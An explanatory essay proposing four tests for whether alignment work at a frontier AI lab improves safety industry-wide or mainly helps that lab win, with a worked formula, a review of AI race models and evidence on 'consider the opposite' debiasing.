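# How to test whether alignment work improves safety at every AI lab or only helps one lab win

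## What the tests ask and why researchers need them

Alignment work is research or engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it happens inside the companies that build and sell those systems, where it can make a product both safer and easier to sell. For example, suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps on a computer, opening files, writing code and sending messages. A researcher there changes how the company trains the agent so that it follows instructions more reliably. The company then tests the old and new agents on 1,000 trial tasks, each with an explicit limit such as "leave the other folders alone". In this invented example, the old agent oversteps the limit 50 times and the new one 10 times. The new agent is safer because it does less damage when it oversteps less often. It is also easier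 to sell because customers will pay more for an agent they can leave unsupervised for an afternoon.

The trial cannot show whether the researcher has made the world safer or mostly helped one company beat its rivals. That depends on whether other companies' agents improve too, and on what happens if this company pulls ahead.

A frontier developer, or "lab" for short, is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Labs compete for customers, investment and staff, and several of them aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can. People call this contest a race partly because a lab with better AI could use it to build the next AI faster, which might extend its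 lead. Labs can still cooperate. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefly opened their models to each other for joint safety testing. But such cooperation is rare, and most researchers who do alignment work at a lab do it for that lab. This matters more than it used to because companies now do a growing share of all safety research, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes.

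### Alignment work that also sells

The invented agent case has a well-known precedent in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people mark which of a model's answers they prefer, and engineers train a second model to predict those preferences. The engineers then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Several alignment researchers developed the method for language models as a first step towards supervising more capable AI, but it also turned out to be very valuable commercially.

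Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, gives a critical account of this history in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites OpenAI's result for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. That comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on raters' judgements, a caveat Ngo credits to Beth Barnes. Still, any product team would want a gain that can make up for a hundredfold difference in size. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on the lab's early chatbot: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

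Ngo finds little in the engineering that would distinguish it from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on risks from advanced AI, described the dispute more neutrally in a July 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that RLHF and its relatives have spread through the whole industry, and that some people take this success as proof that they were commercial inventions all along. But rival labs would also copy a real safety measure if it happened to make models more useful, so wide adoption shows that a technique is commercially useful without settling whether it also makes powerful AI less dangerous. Ngo's complaint is that the people involved could no longer tell whether they were making AI safer or speeding it up, though he does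 not claim to know that speeding it up has been bad for the world.

### Two stories about how the work helps

A researcher who believes that alignment work at a lab reduces risk usually has one of two stories in mind, often without separating them.

In the first story, alignment work makes AI safer whoever builds it. A researcher finds a better way to keep agents within their instructions, other labs adopt it, and accidents become rarer across the industry. Which lab the researcher works for matters little, except that some discoveries need access to the most capable models.

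On the second story, the work helps a more careful company win. The reasoning is that somebody is going to build extremely powerful AI, and developers differ in how well they would handle it. A person's favoured developer is the one they think would handle it best, often their employer. Anything that brings that developer customers, money and talent then counts as a kind of safety work, because it makes that developer more likely to be in front when the stakes are highest. Karnofsky calls it legitimate for a company to race to build AI first so that it can do more good in that position than others would. He also calls it "a very thin line to walk", since the company has to try to win and to behave well at the same time.

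A single project can fit both stories. If the researcher's lab publishes its training method, other developers' agents improve, and the lab may still have a year of better sales before they catch up. The stories can also conflict, as two essays critical of safety research show. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (p(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe) assumes that safety measures slow a developer down. It argues that, without regulation, cautious labs adopt the measures and fall behind while reckless labs skip them, so the leading lab ends up more reckless than it would have been. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that alignment techniques help companies turn AI into products. Which objection applies depends largely on the safety tax, meaning the money, speed or model performance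 a developer gives up by adopting a safety measure. A measure with a high tax is open to the first objection. The instruction-following agent gives its developer a net benefit, so it avoids the first objection but is open to the second.

### Why the second story is easy to believe

If the first story were false, a researcher could discover this more easily than if the second were. To check the first, they can look at whether other labs adopted the method. To check the second, they need to judge which lab would have led without the work, how that lab would have behaved, and how much better the favoured developer will behave. None of this is observable at the time, and some of it never will be. Ngo makes the general point that the future could go so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which their work helps, and that outside incentives draw them towards the possibilities that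 suit them. He thinks the problem is worst inside AI companies.

The financial incentives are large. According to *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, labs pay nearly all their staff substantially in shares, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release, and those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Fore (2026) has since reported, in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, that a planned stock-market listing could bring unprecedented wealth to the company's more than 2,500 employees. By then, Anthropic was asking job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, he stressed that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest. "I no longer have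 anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an Axios *Scoop* (2026).

Shares may not be the strongest influence, though. Joe Carlsmith announced his move from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), and commenters argued at length about his equity. An Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their shares was a tiny fraction of the pressure on their judgement. They said they were influenced more by their social circle, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. Another commenter replied that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. Both have a point, but neither offers evidence beyond introspection. Carlsmith accepted the shares for the time being and said he might give them up later, acknowledging that a decision in favour of safety could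 cost him money.

Salary, shares, friends and status are all at the one company, and in the second story that company's success is good for humanity. These influences all favour believing the second story, so it hardly matters here which is strongest. They can distort a judgement without anyone lying. A commenter on *What just happened?* argues that people rarely tell themselves they will do harm for money; their beliefs drift until the rewarding thing looks harmless or even helpful. On this account, clever people aren't protected, because they produce better justifications.

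This doesn't show that the second story is false. People can be right or wrong about which lab is most careful whether or not they own shares in one. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and when his interviewer raised the family's stake in the company, he called the concern "totally legitimate" and told listeners to weigh his arguments instead of trusting him. He added that ideology and personal history also distort people's views, which is fair and applies to critics of AI companies too. Given these biases, it makes sense to ask questions about the project whose answers depend as little as possible on how one feels about the company.

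### The four tests

There are four such questions:

1. The rival test: would one still welcome the work if a competing lab did it?
2. The lost-race test: what is the work worth if one's own lab does not build the decisive systems, meaning those whose behaviour settles how the arrival of very powerful AI turns out?
3. The publication test: could the lab give the work to all developers, and if not, why not?
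4. The lead test: how much of the work's value disappears if no firm stays ahead?

All four tests drop the assumption that one's own lab is special or will win, then check how much of the project's value remains. If most of it does, the project rests mainly on the first story. If most of it vanishes, the project rests on the second, and anyone defending it must also defend the favoured developer. This result shows what the case for the work depends on, but it doesn't show that the work is harmful.

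The answers depend on whether a lab shares the work as well as on its technical content. Suppose two researchers at different labs find the same way to keep agents within their instructions. One lab publishes the training method and the trial tasks, while the other keeps both secret because its agent is now the most reliable on the market. The first researcher can say that the work would keep much of its value if the lab went bankrupt next year, provided other developers use the method and tasks. The second can point to fewer accidents among the lab's own customers, which is a real benefit, but any further benefit depends on the lab's market position. Although the researchers have written the same code, they should give different answers to at least the second and third questions.

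### Where the tests come from

Nobody appears to have published a standard protocol under this name. The four tests combine ideas from several writers, and the two most important of those writers disagree about whether people worried about AI should work at AI companies.

Karnofsky argues that a lab can "export" safety. A company at the frontier takes a measure that might reduce risk, finds out what breaks when engineers try to use it, and keeps working until the measure is cheap enough for a competitive business to adopt. Other companies are then more likely to adopt it, and may feel some pressure to. He compares this to solar power, where heavy early spending on research eventually produced something that could compete on its own merits. His list includes two other routes that reach beyond the company's own products. A reputation for responsibility can attract talent and so force rivals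 to compete on safety, and the company can produce evidence about how powerful models behave, which the public can use whatever the rivals do.

The most useful passage for anyone designing a test is Karnofsky's reply to his interviewer, Rob Wiblin. Wiblin suggested that the most reckless lab at the frontier might determine the outcome, in which case making a safe company safer would change little. Karnofsky conceded that much of this is "totally true if there's no exporting". He is a prominent defender of working at a frontier lab and has every reason to put the case strongly, yet he rests most of it on what reaches other developers rather than on making that lab's own models safe. Outsiders can use the lost-race and publication tests to check whether anything does reach other developers.

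The other main idea is Ngo's advice to assume, when deciding what to work on, that "you are choosing on behalf of a significantly wider range of people" than yourself. His reasons include that the choice helps set norms and that others may copy it. He thinks people who took this advice would be much less likely to justify racing by saying they are the good guys, because people at every lab can say that about themselves. The rival test turns this advice into a question about a single project. Ngo doesn't give a procedure for applying his principle, and he calls it blunt, especially for people in unusual positions.

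An older aim lies behind both, which Ngo summarises as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities", or choosing work that improves AI's safety more than its power. This aim is hard to use as a test because, in the opening case, the same change makes the agent both safer and more powerful, and its designer can argue indefinitely about which improved more. It is often easier to ask who benefits from a technique than which kind of progress it represents. The lead test comes mostly from the dispute over favoured developers, where opinion has shifted before. Ngo's preceding post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, lists trusting Anthropic too much among the field's current mistakes and compares it to the same people's earlier trust in OpenAI.

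The four tests concern who benefits from the work once it exists. They don't measure how much difference the researcher's own effort made, so a project can do well on all four even if another team would have finished it a month later.

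## Splitting a project's value into its parts

A little algebra shows what each of the four tests removes from the case for a project, and why only part of the project's value depends on opinions about particular companies.

### The formula

Suppose that exactly one developer will build the decisive systems. For each developer, let p be the chance that it is the one, and let s be the chance that things go well if it is. "Go well" here means that no catastrophe follows. With three developers A, B and C, the chance of a good outcome is

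V = p(A) × s(A) + p(B) × s(B) + p(C) × s(C)

The three values of p add up to 1, so V is an average of the three values of s, weighted by how likely each developer is to be the one that matters.

A project can change any of these six numbers. Write Δp and Δs for the changes. For each developer, the new product is (p + Δp) × (s + Δs), which multiplies out to ps + pΔs + sΔp + ΔpΔs. Taking away the old product ps and adding up over the developers gives the project's value. If A did the work, it has these parts:

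- Own-lab value is p(A) × Δs(A), the gain from making A's own systems safer.
- Other-lab value is p(B) × Δs(B) + p(C) × Δs(C), the gain from making everyone else's systems safer.
- Positional value is the sum of s × Δp over all developers, the gain or loss from changing who is likely to lead.
- The interaction term is the sum of Δp × Δs. It is usually tiny, because it multiplies two small changes.

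A project may also speed up or slow down the whole field, which changes how much time everyone has to learn to make these systems safe. This pace effect is easiest to treat as a separate change to every s. If it lowers each s by 0.005, V falls by exactly 0.005, whatever each lab's chance of winning.

Positional value depends on the labs' levels of s, while own-lab and other-lab value include changes in s but not its level. The values of p must add up to 1, so any increase in A's p lowers its rivals' combined p by the same amount. Positional value equals A's gain in p multiplied by the difference between A's s and the average s of the labs whose p fell. If all the labs would handle powerful AI equally well, that difference is zero and so is the positional value, however much the project increases A's market share.

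### Two illustrative projects

The numbers in this example are invented only to show the arithmetic. Lab A, one's own, has a 0.3 chance of building the decisive systems, lab B has a 0.4 chance, and lab C has a 0.3 chance. Their values of s are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so A is the most careful and C the least. The baseline chance of a good outcome is 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.50.

Project 1 is a training method that A publishes. It raises A's s by 0.03, B's by 0.02 and C's by 0.01, because A's engineers know the method best and C's put the least effort into it. Its own-lab value is 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009. Its other-lab value is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.011. No lab's chance of winning changes, so the total gain is 0.020, or two percentage points.

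Project 2 is reliability work that A keeps in-house. It raises A's s by only 0.01, but it also improves A's product, and the extra revenue raises A's p by 0.05 while lowering B's by 0.03 and C's by 0.02. The own-lab value is 0.003. The positional value is 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.03 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.007, and the interaction term adds 0.0005, for a total of 0.0105.

Both projects help, and a researcher at A could honestly say that either one makes the world safer. But two-thirds of Project 2's value comes from making A more likely to win, and that part is worth having only if A is more careful than the labs it displaces.

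| Case | Own-lab | Other-lab | Positional | Interaction | Pace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1, done by A | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Project 1, done by B | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Project 2, done by A | 0.003 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0105 |
| Project 2, done by B | 0.004 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0035 |
| Project 2, done by A, with a pace effect | 0.003 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.0005 | −0.005 | 0.0055 |

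### What each test does to the numbers

The rival test swaps the labs. Suppose B did Project 2 instead of A, and the shift in the chances of winning were mirrored, so that B gains 0.05, A loses 0.03 and C loses 0.02. The total value falls from 0.0105 to 0.0035. Making B's systems safer is worth slightly more than making A's safer was, because B is more likely to win than A was. But the positional value turns negative, because more of B's gain comes from A, which is careful, than from C, which is careless. If the labs are swapped in Project 1, so that B's s rises by 0.03, A's by 0.02 and C's by 0.01, the total hardly changes. The two versions of a project differ mostly in positional value, so the rival test is a way of finding it.

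Project 2's positional value is positive only if A is more careful than the labs that lost ground, whose average s, weighted by how much each lost, is 0.46. If A's s is below 0.46, the positional value is negative. Below 0.39, it outweighs the safety improvement, and the whole project does harm. A researcher who puts A's s at 0.6 may feel sure that it clears both thresholds, but two well-informed people could disagree about a company by that much.

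In the lost-race test, A is out, so we divide the chances of B and C by 0.7 to make them add up to 1 again. Project 1 is still worth 0.011/0.7, or about 0.016, while Project 2 is worth almost nothing (about −0.0002, because it reduced B's chances by a slightly larger proportion than C's). Only other-lab value remains, scaled up because only other labs' systems now matter.

The lead test sets every Δp to zero. Project 1 loses nothing, while Project 2 loses 0.0075 of its 0.0105, or about 71%. Project 2 keeps its own-lab value, so the lead test and the lost-race test can give different answers about the same project. Work that makes only A's systems safer passes the lead test because it doesn't need A to pull ahead, but is worthless if A loses.

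The publication test estimates how much own-lab value could become other-lab value. If A published the method behind Project 2, and this raised every lab's s by 0.01 without changing who was likely to win, the project would be worth 0.010 instead of 0.0105. The two figures are close only by coincidence. But the 0.010 doesn't depend on A being the careful lab, so anyone unsure whether A is careful should prefer publication.

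None of the tests isolates the pace effect, so it has to be estimated separately. If Project 2 attracts investment that speeds up the whole field and lowers every s by 0.005, its total falls to 0.0055. The same reduction would occur if B had done the work or if A lost, and if A lost, Project 2 would have made things worse. A project could therefore pass all four tests and still do harm. Ngo's worry that RLHF may have sped up the whole field is about this kind of harm.

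The effect on speed could be large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its main scenario, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the probability by about two percentage points, as much as Project 1's whole effect. Speeding the industry up by a week would raise it by about half a percentage point. Gan says these scenario figures aren't estimates of real risk. Delay helps in the model because safety researchers learn things in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay could increase the risk, because the extra months would only mean longer exposure to dangerous systems.

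### A published race model

The idea of multiplying a chance of winning by a chance of safety is much older than Gan's paper. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a simple model that later writers on AI races still start from. Comparing that model with the formula above shows the assumptions behind the formula.

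In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

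Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But the team was going to win one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

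s = µ/(en)

or when s reaches its maximum of 1, if that comes first. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams and when they mind more about losing. It also falls when µ is small, because then skill counts for little and cutting corners counts for a lot.

"Racing to the Precipice" solves two more cases. When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more care, since they can do so and still have a good chance of winning. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, again up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would gain too little from overtaking to justify the extra risk. For three teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give a probability of disaster of 33% with no information, 50% with private information and 53% with full information. Halving the enmity lowers these to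 0%, 25% and 32%. The paper describes it as surprising that more information makes the race more dangerous.

Their model and the formula share two strong assumptions, that one team wins and that only the winner's safety matters. The formula treats s as a given fact about a developer, whereas in the race model each team chooses s under pressure and gets a higher p by accepting a lower s. Project 2 raises both at once, which no team in the race model can do by adjusting its precautions. It would need a safety measure that also improves its chance of winning. A less burdensome safety method available to everyone looks more like an increase in µ, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. With three teams, e = 1 and no information, raising µ from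 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 33%.

The race model also has no favoured developer. All the teams follow the same rule, and with no information they all choose the same s, so moving the probability of winning from one team to another achieves nothing. With full information, the size of the lead matters, but not who holds it. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the winner's s is 0.3. An extra 0.1 of capability for the leader raises that to 0.4, and the same 0.1 for the runner-up lowers it to 0.2. This gives people who want to help a front-runner an argument that doesn't rely on its good character, but the argument would apply equally to a front-runner they disliked.

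The model also includes enmity, e. V gives a good outcome the same value whoever brings it about, which corresponds to e = 0, and in the no-information case teams with e = 0 choose complete safety. A researcher who believes a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe has a high e, and in this model, when all the teams believe this, they all take fewer precautions. Favouring one developer can therefore lower the values of s that the researcher is treating as fixed.

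*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) stays closer to the formula. It replaces the rule that the highest score always wins with a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds. A side's payoff is its own s times its chance of winning, plus its rival's s times the rival's chance of winning, with the second part reduced for enmity. Without enmity, this is V for two developers. The results depend heavily on how sharply a lead affects the odds. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary for general readers by the same three researchers, reports that when luck plays a large enough role the race is perfectly safe, because cutting corners gains too little. If luck mostly decides who wins, the better product in Project 2 will shift p by much less than 0.05.

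### What the formula leaves out

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the assumption of a single winner could fail if several developers reach advanced AI within a short time, or if espionage and independent discovery spread it. At the opposite extreme, all three labs build systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and all three must go well. If the risks are independent, the chance of a good outcome is the product of the values of s instead of their average: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Project 1 raises this by about 0.014 and Project 2 by 0.002, so Project 1 is worth about seven times as much as Project 2, compared with about twice as much under the original formula. Positional value disappears because there is no race to win. This is close to Wiblin's suggestion that the most reckless lab could determine the outcome.

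Some recent models are built this way. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose shared risk depends on how far the more capable one, whichever firm that is, exceeds a common safety threshold. In this model too, helping one firm overtake the other does not by itself improve safety. Slower development at the frontier reduces the danger, as does faster progress on safety that covers both firms.

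The formula also assumes that rivals don't react. If B loses customers to A's more reliable agent, it might cut its own safety work to catch up. Project 2 would then lower B's s, and the project's true value would be below 0.0105. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so changing one affects the other. Rivals may also respond in either direction. Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the commercial prize is large enough relative to what each lab would keep anyway, and speed up if it isn't. Project 1 may also change how labs behave, since in some models labs that receive better safety knowledge use part of it to go faster.

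Leaving out how others react can change a conclusion. *An AI race with China can be better than not racing* does a similar calculation for two countries. It uses guesses of a 10% chance of extinction if the United States wins a race, 20% if China wins it, and 15% if the United States stays out and China builds the technology alone. After adding guesses about how good each surviving future would be, it finds that racing comes out ahead, which surprised its author. One commenter replied that the biggest omission was game theory. If both countries would prefer to go slowly, each one's decision to race affects the other's, and a calculation that ignores this will mislead both. The result may therefore be wrong even if the inputs are right. The objection applies equally to a company deciding whether to do Project 2.

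The last problem is that nobody can measure s, so the people who build these models mostly pick a value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 0.85 for any player that races. The calculation about China used 10% for the risk under an American lead, although a footnote gives its author's own figure as about 55%. The choice matters a lot for Project 2, where moving A's s up or down by 0.1 puts the project's positional value anywhere from 0.002 to 0.012. With the pace effect of −0.005 included, the project does net harm unless A's s is above 0.49.

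The changes in s for Project 1 are also guesses. If B and C get only half the benefit, Project 1's other-lab value drops from 0.011 to 0.0055. But researchers can check that guess later, for instance by testing whether B's agents overstep their limits less often, while they can't check the guess for A's s.

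## Would the work still be good if a rival lab did it?

In the worked example, the unpublished reliability project lost two-thirds of its value when lab B did it instead of lab A. A researcher can make the same swap without numbers by imagining that a competitor announces the project tomorrow and asking which fact about the competitor, if any, makes the news less welcome.

### How to run the test

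The test starts with a written description of the project that doesn't name the company. It should cover what the work changes, who will get it, what the developer gains commercially and what the developer plans to do next. For the agent project it might read: "A developer has found a training method that reduces how often its agent oversteps explicit limits, from 5% of trial tasks to 1%. It will keep the method secret and sell the agent for longer unsupervised jobs." The description should omit words like "responsible" and "safety-focused", because using them would judge the owner in advance.

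Next, the researcher decides whether the world would be better off if this developer went ahead, and writes down the verdict with the main reason for it. They then judge the project again under their own lab's name, followed by the names of two rivals, ideally one they respect and one they distrust. With only a distrusted rival, the exercise mostly measures dislike. Wherever the verdict changes, the researcher writes down the fact about the owner that changed it.

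Suppose the researcher finds the anonymous project mildly good, their own lab's version very good and one rival's version bad. To explain the difference, they write down that their lab will bring in outside testers before it lets the agent work unsupervised for a whole day, and that its leaders would withdraw the product if it went wrong.

The last step is to ask whether a sceptical person at the rival could check each fact. They could check the first if the lab has published its testing plan and the testers' report. The second rests on an impression of people they have never met, so they couldn't check it, and they may well have the same impression of their own bosses.

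A project doesn't necessarily fail the test if the verdict changes when a rival lab does the work. But the case for preferring one's own lab is only as strong as the facts listed to support it.

Insiders know which lab owns a project, so their first judgment of it is never fully blind. It helps to compare real cases where rival labs did similar work. For example, alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all used human feedback to train chat models within a few years of each other. Insiders who saw their own lab's version as alignment work and the other two as racing can ask what the difference was.

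### Older versions of the idea

Philosophers have long used swaps like this to catch people making exceptions for themselves. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant says to act only on a maxim, roughly a personal policy, that you could also will as a law for everyone. For example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises. A lab's policy can fail in the same way. Keeping its safety methods secret while learning from everyone else's papers works well for one lab, but if every lab did it, there would be no papers to learn from.

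R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, treated universalizability as part of what moral words mean. On his account, someone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same about anyone in a relevantly similar situation, even when the speaker would be the one affected. His example in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) is a creditor who wants his debtor imprisoned but himself owes money to a third man.

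Under Hare's rule, a moral judgment can depend on an actor's properties but not on its name. "It's fine because it's us" breaks this rule. "It's fine because the developer lets outside testers in" satisfies it, and applies equally to a rival that does the same. The rule therefore requires researchers to name the property that makes their lab different. A familiar weakness is that people can describe a property so narrowly that only they have it.

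John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves. A researcher could similarly ask which rule about sharing safety methods they would choose if they didn't know which lab would employ them next year. This question is useful for choosing rules, but it leaves out too much to judge a single project, since the owner's safeguards may matter a great deal. In the rival test, the researcher first ignores who owns the project, then considers facts about the owner one at a time.

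In 2006, during a debate about enhancing human intelligence, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for how things already are. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity has to consider whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they think both would be bad, they are claiming that the present level is about right, and they should explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias. The rival test assigns the burden of proof in the same way. Someone who would welcome a project at their own lab but regret it at every other lab may be right, but they should explain the difference.

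### Why insiders need the test

In *What just happened?*, Ngo worries about convenient reasoning inside AI companies. One common example was the argument that someone else would build the same thing anyway. Ngo doesn't clearly remember how the ChatGPT team justified its launch, but he expects that they reasoned this way. He points out that the likeliest "someone else" was another group of researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment and were telling themselves the same thing. Each group could have asked whether it would accept that excuse from the others.

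Ngo's second example comes from his time at OpenAI. He recalls that in 2022 or 2023 Sam Altman, the company's head, argued that faster progress on algorithms would help with safety by reducing a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a later breakthrough could suddenly exploit. Ngo took the argument at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would produce far more computing power. He now says that Altman was lying about his motives, though this is one former employee's interpretation. Ngo also says he was "flinching away" from the possibility that he should stop taking the claims at face value. He would have had less reason to flinch if a rival's chief executive had made the same argument.

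Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, wrote the comment on Ngo's post, mentioned earlier, about people's beliefs drifting until what rewards them looks harmless. He blames an "epistemic distortion field", created by money, status and power, that affects people's unspoken beliefs as well as the reasons they give.

Kulveit illustrates the incentives with his own group. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed how language models were held back by having nowhere to work through their thoughts, as a person can with pen and paper. They thought that fixing this, like several similar ideas, would be an easy way to make AI more capable, so they published nothing about these ideas and continued their theoretical work. He says they got almost no credit for this restraint, and that the group struggled to keep people and raise money, though its funding has since improved.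 Kulveit has a stake in this anecdote, but it is easy to believe because a group can't use unwritten papers to win grants.

Other commenters thought Kulveit was overstating the case, because some people do turn down lucrative lab jobs without talking themselves into anything. He agrees that this is possible and guesses that he knows a few dozen people who could do it.

If he is right about everyone else, researchers gain little by asking themselves whether they are being honest, because they will sincerely report a belief that has already shifted. Changing the owner's name at least gives them a different question to answer. But their beliefs about rivals may have shifted too, and an insider may sincerely see every competitor as reckless. That is why researchers also need the final step, which is to ask what someone at the rival lab could check.

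### Does imagining the opposite reduce bias?

The closest experimental evidence is *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Its two experiments, with 150 participants in all, tested whether people judge more fairly when prompted to think about the opposite possibility.

In the first experiment, participants who supported or opposed the death penalty evaluated studies of whether it deters murder. People tend to find fault with whichever study contradicts them. Lord and colleagues told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask at each step whether they would have rated the same study equally highly if its results had pointed the other way. The second experiment examined people's tendency to test an impression of someone's personality by looking for signs that it is right. Besides giving explicit instructions, the researchers tried materials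 that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, prompting people to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than telling them to be fair did.

The instruction in the first experiment closely resembles the rival test, which keeps the project the same and changes its owner. The result is encouraging, because the instruction worked better than asking participants to be objective, as a lab might ask its staff to be. But the participants' salaries, shares and friendships didn't depend on their answers. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI researchers judging their own employers, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

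Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that the method also worked on experts in a realistic setting. They studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, and found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that people could consider any plausible alternative, not only the exact opposite, and tested the idea in three experiments. That is a reason to choose rival labs that could realistically have done the project.

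One technique compared in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* requires people to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis. In the rival test, a researcher could go beyond imagining and write three reasons why someone at a competitor might object to their project. Taking an outsider's position may also help. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* notes that people are less prone to the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting work to finish too soon, when they estimate how long someone else will take.

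The benefits can be small, though. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from about 74% to 68%. Each effect was about a third of a standard deviation and was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Service ratings didn't reliably change.

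A study of police investigations, *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, found no benefit. It encouraged some of its 293 participants to try to prove their own belief wrong, others to focus on the evidence instead of a particular suspect, and others to do both. None of these instructions made participants better at judging whether an innocent suspect was guilty, though most passed checks that the instructions had registered. The researchers suggest that the instructions were too brief and that structured methods used over a longer period work better. If so, asking the rival-lab question in passing probably won't help much. A written version, used when the project starts and again before the lab decides what to publish, is more likely to help.

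It is also unclear what a successful correction does. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible explanations. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may become less certain and retreat to the middle. Either way, their opinion becomes more moderate but not necessarily more accurate. If one lab really were much more careful than its rivals, moving to the middle would make its staff less accurate. So a researcher shouldn't treat the softened opinion as the result of the test. The facts they wrote down are more useful because other people can examine them.

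### Choosing as if for many people

The rival test only asks researchers to judge like cases alike. Ngo's advice that people should assume they are choosing for many others as well as themselves asks for more. He gives six reasons for it:

1. A person's choices set norms for the field, and good norms help to build a community whose members can trust one another.
2. Others will copy the choice, either because they trust the person's judgement or because the person has made it more socially acceptable.
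3. It is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it, because someone who underestimates it is making a more important decision than they realise.
4. Someone who was right about one problem, such as the risk from AI, is more likely to be right about others, so their work may have an unusually large effect.
5. Other people's decisions may be logically correlated with one's own. Two people who reason alike from similar information will tend to reach the same decision even if they never communicate.
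6. Many people have the Kantian intuition that one should act only in ways that everyone could.

Ngo thinks people who followed this advice would be much less likely to join or stay at an unethical organisation in order to limit the harm it does. He recommends erring on the side of applying the advice too often.

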